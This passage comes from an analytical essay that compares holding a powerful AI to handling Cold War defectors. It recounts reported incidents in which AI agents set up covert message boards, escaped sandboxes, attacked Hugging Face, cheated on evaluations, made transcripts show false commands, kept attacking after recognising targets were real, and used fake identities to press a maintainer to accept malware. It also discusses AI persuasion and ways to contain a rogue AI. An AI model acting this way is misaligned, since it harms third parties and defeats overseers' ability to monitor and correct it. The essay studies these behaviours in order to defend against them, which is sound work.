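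The two cases also call for different responses. If a rival government has taken the weights, it will probably want to keep them to itself, and the host can threaten it or bargain with it. If a copy is running itself on scattered servers, the host has no government to pressure. But the first case can turn into the second, because the thief would know even less about the AI than the host did and might connect it to the internet within the first week.

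### Weights compared with what a defector knows

A defector's secrets are small enough to pass on in conversation. Yurchenko exposed two of Moscow's American sources in his first few hours of questioning, and the KGB could not have prevented this by limiting the documents he carried. In this respect, weights are easier for a host to contain, because nobody can memorise or recite a trillion numbers.

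The techniques and design know-how used to improve AI systems resemble a defector's knowledge. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), examines these insights and lists 44 ways to attack them. Unlike weights, the insights generally do not sit in one file that a guard can watch. They are spread across source code, documents, messages and people's memories, and some can pass to an outsider in a few lines of code, a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

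The report's main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means limiting where a complete insight exists and who has access to it. A host would need this for its own staff. Engineers who studied a harboured AI closely would learn something about how it worked, and one of them could take that knowledge to a rival, who might then improve its own model without seeing the weights. At the report's two highest security levels, the protections could include isolated facilities and restrictions on travel, remote work and communication. The AI's keepers would then live under some of the rules that hosts usually impose on defectors.

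### Once a copy is out

When Yurchenko disappeared, CIA and FBI men searched one neighbourhood for one man. A search for a copy of the weights would start with indirect signs, such as large file transfers, unusual activity on AI chips, newly installed software for running models, and network scanning. Air and colleagues expect these signs to be hard to use because ordinary AI work produces many of them too, and because their agents moved and installed the weights differently from one run to the next.

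The search might also be too slow. In their longest test, the researchers started Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada with a single prompt. It broke into a machine in the United States and copied itself there. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the copy in Finland did the same to one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and no person intervened until the researchers stopped it. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for an organisation to detect an intrusion. The researchers had prepared all the targets, so a real chain would move more slowly or break, but even a much slower one could stay ahead of the investigators.

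The host also could not switch off the copies it found unless it controlled the machines they ran on. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) observes that even a company running its own AI has no single switch to turn it off, because strong systems run across many computers. OpenAI told Axios that it is aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Inside a host's data centre, such procedures could stop the original within seconds.

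Gruetzemacher divides the response to an AI outside human control into two steps. Containment takes away the computers, networks or power that it needs to operate freely, and neutralisation then removes it. Disconnecting networks is expensive, so a country will want them back within days, and if any working copy of the AI survives when they are reconnected, the authorities will have to start again. He expects removal to be much harder when the AI resists, since it may leave dormant copies behind or persuade someone to protect it.

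### Options against an AI that has spread worldwide

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for RAND, Vermeer (2025) examines three options the United States could use alone and at short notice if an AI had already spread around the world and threatened a catastrophe. He finds serious problems with all of them.

The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons at high altitude, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages the electronics the AI runs on. Vermeer estimates that covering an area the size of the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 detonations. Nobody can predict how much equipment would fail. A windowless building with metal siding would cut the field inside it to a tenth, and large data centres may be similarly shielded. The pulse might damage the power grid more than the computers, which could hurt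 the people fighting the AI more than the AI. The detonations would also look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear states.

Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, but it may not be possible. The big backbone companies could withdraw the routing information that networks use to direct traffic, but the American government would need control of nearly all of them at once, and most are probably based abroad. Disabling the 13 root servers of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, looks more feasible because nine of the 12 organisations that run them have their headquarters in the United States. But other computers keep stored copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically cutting the connections would involve more than 1,000 exchange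 points and hundreds of undersea cables.

Even a successful internet shutdown would only contain the AI. People would then have to organise its removal from machines all over the world without using the internet.

The third option is to release other software against the AI. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would copy themselves widely and use up the computing power the AI needed, and hunter-killer programs that would find and delete it. These are more precise than a nuclear pulse, but nobody has shown that they would work, and they could get out of control themselves.

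Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, which he thinks would usually be better when the authorities know where the AI is. A host that had lost one copy might have a few hours in which local measures could work, if it discovered the loss and could trace the file. After that it would need help from other governments and from the companies whose servers the copies might be using. Vermeer concludes that countries should arrange this cooperation before a crisis. A state secretly harbouring an AI would have made no such arrangements, and it would have to admit that it had been holding the AI before it could ask for help.

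## Whether an AI can act outside while its weights stay put, and how fast

An AI can do damage elsewhere while every copy of its weights stays on its host's machines. OpenAI discovered this in July 2026, after its agents had spent three days attacking Hugging Face from OpenAI's computers. The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives the times of many events to the minute, so readers can study the incident as a failure of custody and see what OpenAI noticed, when it noticed, and how long it took to act.

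### The warnings before July

OpenAI's agents mostly had no direct internet access, but many of them installed software from the same internal package service, using a shared login OpenAI had given them. On 8 May an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on Google Drive files the agent could not open. The agent tried to reach the internet through the package service and failed, but left a file there. On 12 May another agent with a missing file wrote a note in the service asking others to upload it. The next day more agents found notes like this and added their own, turning the service into a message board using only the shared login.

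On 26 May, agents reached the internet through a flaw in the package service, partly using information from the board. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and saw instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not describe any action that followed.

A month later, agents gained administrator rights over the package service. They were working on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. The next day, 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a scan of the research network. Responders traced the scan to the ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

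The alarm worked, and the people who answered it understood much of what they saw. The staff expected to see hacking in a test of hacking ability, which may be why it did not worry them more. Yurchenko's guard had a similar problem, because a shopping trip and a restaurant meal looked like ordinary parts of a defector's week.

The agents kept their administrator rights for eight more days. On 4 July they sent the package service so much traffic that it stopped working. While restoring it the next day, responders found that somebody had created an unauthorised user and installed programs that could run commands. They took the service offline and rebuilt it without the shared login, then told its developer about the flaw. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or see why it mattered. The company resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

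The rebuild erased the old messages but could not change what the models had learned. OpenAI had trained the incident's main model during the weeks when agents were using the board and getting online through the package service, and it later found that this training had rewarded improvised communication between agents. A host that cleaned its machines after an incident and then restarted the same model could have the same problem again.

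### The attack on Hugging Face

Agents reached the public internet again just after midnight on 8 July (times are in UTC unless stated otherwise). By that afternoon they had set up a new message board, and late that evening one agent started another, which became the main one.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main board between 8 and 13 July. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so only a small minority used the board. The agents on the board sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the attackers ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and never meant to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and Cotra work for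 METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research. They spent six unpaid days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could cover, agreed the questions with them, and could redact non-public information.

Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to generate the correct answers without doing the tasks. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would inspect their records and reject improperly obtained answers. According to Wijk and colleagues, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how this scorer worked. OpenAI says more simply that they were looking for solutions online. OpenAI did not run the check the agents were trying to defeat, so the attack grew out of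 a mistake about how the test was scored.

On 10 July an agent found login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, and posted them on the board. Early the next morning the same agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose confidential information. At 16:07 that day, an agent ran its first command on one of those servers. In under 13 hours the agents went from running code on one machine to administrator-level access across several clusters, which are groups of servers that run as a single system.

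The agents eventually ran code on 41 of the machines that process Hugging Face's datasets. They downloaded four private code repositories and took credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging. They also broke into a testing application belonging to a customer of another company, Modal, and relayed traffic through it. A host would therefore have to consider harm to organisations that neither it nor the AI had set out to attack.

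The host did not end the attack. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same time. Wijk and colleagues think an unexpected outside process probably killed them, but do not know why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### How OpenAI found its own agents

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the intruder had affected its data.

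OpenAI's monitoring tool raised the decisive alert at 12:03 on 19 July, after unusual activity inside the company's network. Agents on another internal model, in a separate test run, had found keys and code that the earlier agents had left in the package service, and used them to become administrators again. Stopping an agent did not cancel its access, because another agent could use the keys it had left behind, even if that agent ran on a different model.

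Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's cloud, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and took full control of an underlying server.

On 20 July the responders found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them in response to a break-in on its own systems. The two companies had apparently been investigating the same attackers. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, blocked the ExploitGym test completely, and made the incident public on 21 July.

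By 23 July OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down all work with the research model's family and locked down the weights. Two days later the company stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. On 29 July it shut down another checkpoint from the same family, a version saved during training, which had been getting little traffic. OpenAI had trained these models and owned or rented every machine involved, yet it took nine days after learning of its agents' role to find the last running version. A host needs a complete list of the copies and versions it runs, which the CIA didn't need when it was holding one man.

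None of these accounts reports that any weights left OpenAI, which is reasonably good evidence, though not proof, that they stayed. OpenAI's long list of what the agents took does not include weights, but the company does not explicitly rule out a copy. Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to examine the extent of the compromise. The best reason to think the weights stayed is that the large projects on the message board were about passing tests, and copying a model would not have helped with that.

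The attack also needed little outgoing data. The largest transfer whose size OpenAI reports was a private 731-megabyte file that came into its systems from outside. A cap on outgoing data is one of the best protections for weights, but it would probably have slowed these agents very little.

### The clocks compared

| Interval | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From Yurchenko leaving his table to his guard reporting it | Less than a day |
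| From the agents' first command at Hugging Face to administrator-level access across several clusters | Under 13 hours |
| From that first command to Hugging Face locking the agents out | About two days |
| From that first command to OpenAI linking its agents to the attack | About nine days |
| From OpenAI's alert on 19 July to its staff starting to stop the runs | Five and a half hours |

The CIA learned of Yurchenko's disappearance the same day because his guard could see that his chair was empty. OpenAI's agents were running on the machines where OpenAI had started them, so there was no absence to notice. OpenAI connected the attack to its agents a week after the attack had ended, and only because a later group of agents set off an alarm inside its own network.

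Once the host finds out, however, an AI is easier to stop than a human defector. The CIA had no means of getting Yurchenko out of the embassy, whereas OpenAI could stop its agents within hours of deciding to. But OpenAI could not undo what they had already done to Hugging Face, which had to replace its credentials and repair its systems.

Nine days is slightly shorter than the ten-day median that Air and colleagues cite for detecting an intrusion, and Hugging Face was much faster. A host with a competent but ordinary security team should probably expect to react about as quickly as these companies did.

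The 13 hours can also make containment seem harder than it is, because the agents were that fast only at the end. Two months passed between the first note in the package service and the first command at Hugging Face, and OpenAI had two weeks to act after the alert of 27 June. A host that stopped the AI at the first serious sign would not have to match its speed during an attack. It would also stop many harmless runs, which would disrupt a laboratory with thousands of experiments far more than a host that wants occasional advice.

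### What machine speed consists of

Much of the agents' speed came from their numbers. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of them, some with enough budget to run for several days, and they could try different approaches at once. Some had identical tasks, and the agent that started the main board passed its notes to one of its duplicates, which had a much larger remaining budget. The duplicate then organised hundreds of other agents, and during its active periods it sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several goals that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time.

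Agents also don't need rest. Yurchenko had to sleep, while his guards worked in shifts. The first command at Hugging Face came at about nine on a Saturday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and the agents had administrator-level access by about ten that night. They had brought down the package service on Independence Day, and the alert of 19 July arrived at about five on a Sunday morning. These times were probably a coincidence, but a host cannot expect an AI to act only during working hours.

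The agents' habit of sharing discoveries probably mattered most. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Greenblatt (2026) writes that within four hours the agents had a universal way to cheat on ExploitGym. On 11 July one agent confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to more than 90%. Each newcomer could use the login details, programs and instructions that others had posted, without repeating their work.

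By contrast, a human defector in Virginia who found a way to deceive his handlers could not teach it to the CIA's other defectors overnight.

Even with sharing, the agents duplicated one another's work and sometimes came into conflict over shared systems. On 10 July they asked the owners of private datasets for access, and some owners did not reply. Hugging Face also rejected some of the agents' requests because they seemed to come from bots. The attack had already slowed considerably by the time of the lock-out, after many of its coordinators stopped at once.

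A host could remove much of this speed by running a single copy at a time, with a time limit and no storage that another copy could read. OpenAI's figures support the time limit, since agents were more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work on a problem. These restrictions would rule out large research projects but would hardly affect a host that mainly wanted answers to questions.

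### What faster alarms can do

OpenAI has a new 30-minute target for alerts. Staff must then show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, or pause the work. The company is also building a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers. It claims that its current monitoring would have caught the agents' early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

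That is OpenAI's claim about a system it expanded after the incident, when it knew what to look for. Wijk and colleagues did not assess its safeguards or its planned repairs. If the claim is right, and staff had paused the run within the allowed time, the attack would not have begun. Even an alarm triggered by the first command at Hugging Face would have left the agents about one hour instead of 13.

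The alert of 27 June reached people in time, but they let the run continue, so a faster page would not have changed their advice. The new rule might have, because it requires staff to pause unless they can show that nothing is wrong. Pausing by default probably helps a host more than receiving alerts minutes sooner.

Alarms also depend on accurate records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had learned to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. At least 96 of the transcripts they reviewed, about 7%, contained such substitutions, all apparently small tests of the method. But OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both accounts can be true only if the monitors read a different record from the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators. A host would need to know which record its monitors read and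 whether the AI could write to it.

However, the agents discussed their plans to cheat quite openly in their chains of thought, so a monitor that read these would have had plenty to find.

The transcripts were too much for people to read in full, and many ran to millions of tokens. The investigators spent roughly $400,000 in computing credits and had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. That model was one of the two in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. A host that used a harboured AI to review the AI's own records would have the same doubt.

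### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reported reviewing 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of these runs, models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environment.

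Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and the same victim. The test's fictional company had the same name as a real website, and when the model could not reach its simulated target, it attacked the real company. It obtained credentials and accessed a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised in its reasoning that the system was real, but it did not stop the attack.

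In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and the model used credentials from that system to go further into the company's network. The model had reasoned that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real, but concluded that everything was staged, partly because the machines showed the year as 2026.

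An internal research model found the third victim, a company, after scanning about 9,000 targets. This model stopped when it concluded that the system it had entered was real, though Anthropic thinks it should have stopped sooner.

Anthropic states that Claude did not copy itself out or deliberately try to escape in any of these runs. The network was open, so Claude didn't have to escape to act outside, and a host worried only about breakouts would have had no barrier to monitor.

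The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic found them on 24 July after one day of searching, though the evidence had been in its records for about three months. Neither of the two victims the company reached had noticed anything. Incidents occurred in about one run in 23,500, so occasional spot checks would not have helped much. Someone who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six incidents.

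### Engineering failure or dangerous capability

These incidents can be read as ordinary engineering failures. Anthropic considers its cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since its models were doing what the test asked but falsely believed they were somewhere else. OpenAI attributes the July attack to a rare combination of impossible tasks, long runs and messages from other agents. Both companies had also switched off safeguards they use with customers, to measure what the models could do without them. When OpenAI repeated the ExploitGym tests in preliminary experiments with the instructions and software it uses in its products, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell more than a hundredfold.

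Both companies stand to benefit from this explanation, because it implies that better engineering will solve the problem and that their products are safe. They also have better evidence than anyone else, and the hundredfold drop is hard to dismiss if it proves accurate.

Other observers disagreed about how much the incidents proved. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler, in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, cautioned that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern, but do show that the risk is no longer hypothetical. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote on the day of Anthropic's announcement that this was "turning into something of a pattern".

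One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last. The investigation gives that view some support. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in the package service, and they got out again within days of OpenAI closing the first ones. The agents also recognised in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the main period of the attack, more than 90% joined in anyway.

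Anthropic's models reached real companies because its network was misconfigured, but that does not explain why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real. Anthropic notes that its newest model behaved best, but accepts that three unrelated incidents are too few to show a trend.

A host would normally run an AI without its developer's added safeguards. The filters, instructions and reviewing models that OpenAI and Anthropic add to their products are separate from the weights. A thief who took only the weights would get the effects of safety training but would have to rebuild the other safeguards. The models in these tests may therefore be a better guide to a harboured AI than the versions customers use.

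A large reduction in bad behaviour also gives less protection when agents can share what they find. If only one in a hundred of the 700 attackers had still been willing to attack, the remaining seven would have been much slower and might have failed. But a single agent found both the exposed login details and the first way to make the servers disclose information.

The two explanations call for different fixes. A host that blamed configuration would check its settings more often, while one that blamed capability would remove connections, including indirect ones such as a shared package service. OpenAI has done both, and it later stopped giving frontier models live internet access in training, which suggests it did not expect correct settings to be enough.

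### A case where isolation held

In October 2026 the Canadian company Cohere reported a smaller incident. Its position was closer to a host's, because it was testing a model it had not built, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. On 23 October Cohere asked the model to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. According to Reuters' *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test*, it instead examined the computer it was on and tried to upload a test file to Alibaba's cloud storage in Beijing. The attempt failed because Cohere's test environment had no internet connection.

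Cohere added that the request could have reached the server from a developer's laptop or any other system with normal network access. It found such behaviour in fewer than one in 100,000 actions. At that rate, there could still be up to 100 attempts a week on a service handling 10 million actions in that time.

Cohere has a commercial reason to publicise the story, because it sells its own models to businesses and governments that want to keep control of their AI, and it competes with free models such as Qwen. Critics also questioned its method. Cohere looked for the cause by giving the model the beginning of a network command and letting it write the rest, according to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server*. A model that has seen thousands of such commands in training will fill in plausible addresses, some of them Alibaba's. Cohere replied that the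 original attempt had happened without this prompting, and it published its raw records so that others could check.

Outside researchers thought the most likely cause was untidy training. The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* reports their argument that if Alibaba's training environments routinely saved files to its own cloud, the model would have learned to do this by default. UA.News' *Cohere says Qwen tried to contact a server in China* reports that one sceptic who reviewed the records was persuaded that Qwen can invent suspicious addresses, but found no confirmation of a deliberate backdoor. According to The Vanguard USA, Cohere believes that nobody outside the laboratory that trained the model can tell a harmless leftover from a deliberate "call home" mechanism.

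The missing connection stopped the upload without anyone having to settle that question. It was an easy test, though, because the model tried to send only one short piece of placeholder text and was not persistent like the 700 agents in July. OpenAI's agents had no direct route out either, but they could reach a service that did. If Cohere's environment had contained such a shared service, the failed upload would be much weaker evidence that the isolation worked.

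## Whether a host can use the AI's answers without being steered by them

Cohere's test environment could block Qwen's upload because nobody needed the file to arrive. A host can't block an AI's answers in the same way, because it took the AI in to get them, so at least one channel between the AI and the host's staff has to stay open.

The risk of being steered by a defector tends to shrink over time. Yurchenko could describe 55 to 60 KGB assets, and after that he had much less to offer. A host can keep bringing an AI new problems, and each good answer is a reason to ask for more. This increases the host's exposure even if the AI gets no less reliable. If one answer in 1,000 misleads the host without anyone noticing, this happens about once every 100 days at ten answers a day, and about once a day at 1,000. To check the answers as carefully at the higher volume, the host would need 100 times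 as many people, and it probably wouldn't hire them, since saving staff time is one of the attractions of using an AI.

### Golitsyn and the "Monster Plot"

Human sources can steer their hosts too. Anatoliy Golitsyn, a KGB officer, defected to the United States on 15 December 1961. He brought facts that the CIA could check, along with a mostly uncheckable theory that the KGB was running an enormous and successful disinformation programme against the West. He also gave new force to existing claims that the KGB had recruited CIA staff. Critics inside the agency later called his theory the "Monster Plot". A defector's influence usually fades as his facts run out, but Golitsyn remained influential because he spent years extending his theory to new cases.

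Nosenko's was the most damaging of these cases. The officers who decided that the KGB had sent him were relying on Golitsyn's theory, and they later imprisoned him for years. They also distrusted the two Soviet diplomats he suggested as recruits. James Angleton, who ran the CIA's Counterintelligence Staff, told people outside the agency that Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer who was then giving the CIA information of great strategic value, was a Soviet provocation. The CIA's 1976 review does not blame Golitsyn for this opinion, and it describes Angleton as already predisposed to the idea of a Soviet penetration. That predisposition probably explains much of Golitsyn's influence.

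That listener, Angleton, also obtained exclusive authority over Golitsyn and decided who could have his information. David Murphy, who headed the Soviet division for most of the Nosenko case, met Golitsyn once and saw little of the raw material. Angleton's staff had no Russian linguist available for either case, so they talked to Golitsyn in English, which he did not speak fluently.

Early in 1962 Golitsyn was diagnosed with a "paranoid personality". His handlers worried that this might interrupt the questioning, but did not treat it as a reason to doubt his information. They apparently thought that if they kept him stable, they could rely on his theoretical generalisations as well as his verifiable facts.

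### The case for suspicion

The officers who believed Golitsyn had good reasons to fear a deception. Kim Philby and George Blake had already betrayed British intelligence, and Heinz Felfe, another Soviet agent, had become deputy head of Soviet counterintelligence in the West German service. Some CIA specialists thought the KGB had promoted Felfe's career by letting him discover real Soviet operations, which they called the "throw-away" technique. Even the 1976 reviewers, who harshly criticized the Monster Plot, found some substance in this account. Murphy and Tennent Bagley, the division's counterintelligence chief, had spent most of their careers in the part of the CIA that the Felfe case affected most. If the account of Felfe's career was right, the KGB had already done something close to what they suspected in Nosenko's case.

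The CIA had also received no current, high-level information about the KGB since another defector arrived in February 1954. It could not easily disregard Golitsyn and had few other sources to compare him with. Nosenko made matters worse by lying about his rank.

These points justify checking Nosenko carefully and keeping him away from secrets, but not accepting Golitsyn's theory, which was much broader than the cases supporting it.

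### Why the tests failed

Angleton's staff gave its opinions of other officers' operations mostly without supporting evidence, so those officers could not check the reasoning for mistakes. The Soviet division's own counterintelligence group competed with Angleton's staff in many respects, but the two groups held similar views for most of the period, so their agreement was weaker confirmation than it looked. The reviewers also doubted that anyone between 1962 and 1976 had known every aspect of the Nosenko case. Limiting who knows what, which RAND recommends for protecting AI secrets, can prevent anyone from noticing that a theory doesn't fit the facts.

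The natural way to test a defector is to check whether his information is accurate, but the throw-away idea, that the KGB might give an impostor real secrets, undermines this test. Suppose officers start with even odds that a man is genuine. If a genuine defector's leads check out nine times in ten and an impostor's only twice in ten, one good lead multiplies the odds by 4.5, raising the chance that he is genuine from 50% to about 82%. But if the KGB gives its impostor enough real secrets that his leads also check out nine times in ten, the chance stays at 50% however many good leads he provides.

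This reasoning has some basis, since Felfe may really have risen that way, but anyone who uses it needs some other observation that would count against it, such as a lead so damaging to the KGB that it would never have given it up just to build an impostor's reputation. Without such a test, little except a confession could have settled the question, which may help explain why Nosenko's keepers pursued one for so long. Their polygraph could not settle it because it was rigged.

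Sacrifice is a poor test of an AI's honesty. The KGB lost something whenever it gave up a real operation, but an AI normally loses nothing by answering correctly. An honest AI would build up a long record of correct answers to questions the host could check, but so would an AI that gave misleading answers only to questions the host could not check.

### Readers and products

An answer can change what its reader believes, or it can have effects when the host uses it. An analyst who reads that a foreign minister is about to resign may brief the cabinet differently. A program written by the AI can do harm even if the engineer who installs it completely distrusts the AI, because it runs the same way whatever the engineer believes.

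The host can reduce the risk from the AI's code by limiting what the program can access when it runs. It can also test the code, but a test shows only how the program behaves on the inputs tried. Suppose a program works perfectly unless it receives one particular 64-bit number. Testers trying a billion numbers a second for a year would cover less than 0.2% of the possibilities. A reviewer might find the trigger by reading the code, if the code is short and plainly written. For a critical system, the host could treat the AI's program as a description of the method and have its own engineers write a new program, though they might copy a flaw in the method itself.

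Physical designs have a similar weakness, since a prototype can pass every test and then fail in conditions nobody tried. With a plan, the host's people carry out the steps and can at least stop halfway if something looks wrong, but by then stopping may no longer help.

### How persuasive AI is

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader in four preregistered experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or an AI without being told which, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject.

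The human persuaders had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000 for the best performers among those who were trained or selected. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They helped choose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further the AI moved it.

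| Human persuaders | Their effect (percentage points) | The AI's lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Coaching helped the debaters only slightly. Forty-three of them practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their earlier conversations. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, an increase that could have been due to chance, and the AI's effect was still 4.1 points larger.

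The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers made it write at a human pace. Normally it averaged 294 words a message and replied in under a second. The restricted version averaged 55 words after a delay of about 92 seconds. Over a typical conversation, this reduced its output from about 1,900 words to about 350, and its factual claims from about 37 to 12. Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of claims explains much of the AI's advantage, whether or not the claims are true. Participants were poor judges of accuracy, since the share of false claims they heard had almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had made things up.

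A host could easily slow its AI down in the same way. But the restricted AI was still about as persuasive as a coached elite debater, and Golitsyn influenced the CIA for years at ordinary human speed in a language he had not mastered. Limiting the length and pace of the AI's answers would therefore remove its measured advantage over people, but would not make it safe to listen to.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional canvasser. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the share of the bonus that participants donated by 21.3 percentage points, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6.

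Most of these effects had faded five to ten months later. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. The fading would not help a host that had to decide the same afternoon. When a host had longer to decide, its analysts might talk to the AI every day, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect.

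The experiments measure how well an AI can persuade when instructed to, not how often it would try to steer its readers without such instructions. Trained analysts might also be harder to persuade than paid volunteers online. The AI's lead was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. Analysts would know they were reading an AI's words, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

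### The maintainer who refused

In a case of unprompted deception, Mythos 5 tried to get malware into an open-source project during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which the institute had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

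In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real project unrelated to the exercise. It then created several fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm. Earlier cases of AI deception documented by METR involved automated graders, according to The Record, whereas this agent relied mainly on deceiving people.

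The maintainer's refusal shows that a person can resist this kind of pressure, but one refusal is little evidence of how often people would. AISI concedes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

The fake identities were meant to look like independent support for the code. An AI behind an air gap could not open accounts on a public website, but it could still invent sources or attribute its own opinion to several imaginary experts. A host should therefore count something as confirmation only if its own staff obtained it separately from the AI.

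Researchers disagree more about what Mythos 5 believed than about what it did. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the episode "a serious failure of alignment". AISI's August report was more cautious because the institute could not tell when the agent thought it was in a test. In some runs, faulty instructions had also made the task look impossible within the rules, but in others the agent had the instructions it needed and still broke the rules.

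Anthropic replayed the recorded session to see what might have changed the outcome. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), the model began the attack in 83% of replays. That fell to 13% when the researchers edited its notes beforehand to warn that real people could be hurt. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, or 5% when it saw explicit evidence that the developers were real. Anthropic attributes this to "momentum", in which the model treats its approach as sound because of its own progress notes.

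The tendency varies between models. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that three others began the attack in 0% to 13% of replays from the same point. But a host that acquired its AI by theft or chance could not choose the best-behaved model.

Anthropic says that Mythos 5 was pursuing the assigned task throughout and had no aims of its own. This is only partly reassuring for a host, because an AI with no loyalty to its developer could still deceive the host's staff if that helped it finish the work they had given it. The replays suggest that warnings work much better at the start of a task than later. A host could therefore set short tasks and start each one in a fresh session, without the AI's earlier notes, but this would limit the AI's ability to carry out long projects.

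### What each defence can do

Narrow questions limit how much the AI can put into an answer. If the host offers four options and accepts only a number from one to four, each answer contains at most two bits of information. This leaves the AI no room to argue or raise a new subject, as Golitsyn did. But even a "yes" can start a war if the question is whether an attack is coming. Narrow questions are therefore most useful when the host already knows the options and can survive choosing the wrong one.

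Independent checks work for facts that the host can find out some other way. If the AI gives five false answers and the host checks a random tenth of everything it says, the host has about a 41% chance of catching at least one. After 20 false answers, the chance rises to about 88%. The calculation assumes that the AI cannot guess which answers the host can check. If it can guess, it might be truthful about troop numbers, which show up on satellite photographs, and misleading about a foreign leader's intentions. Golitsyn's CIA handlers made the mistake of trusting his theories more because his facts were accurate. A host would do better to keep a separate record for each type of question and give the AI no credit on the types the host cannot check.

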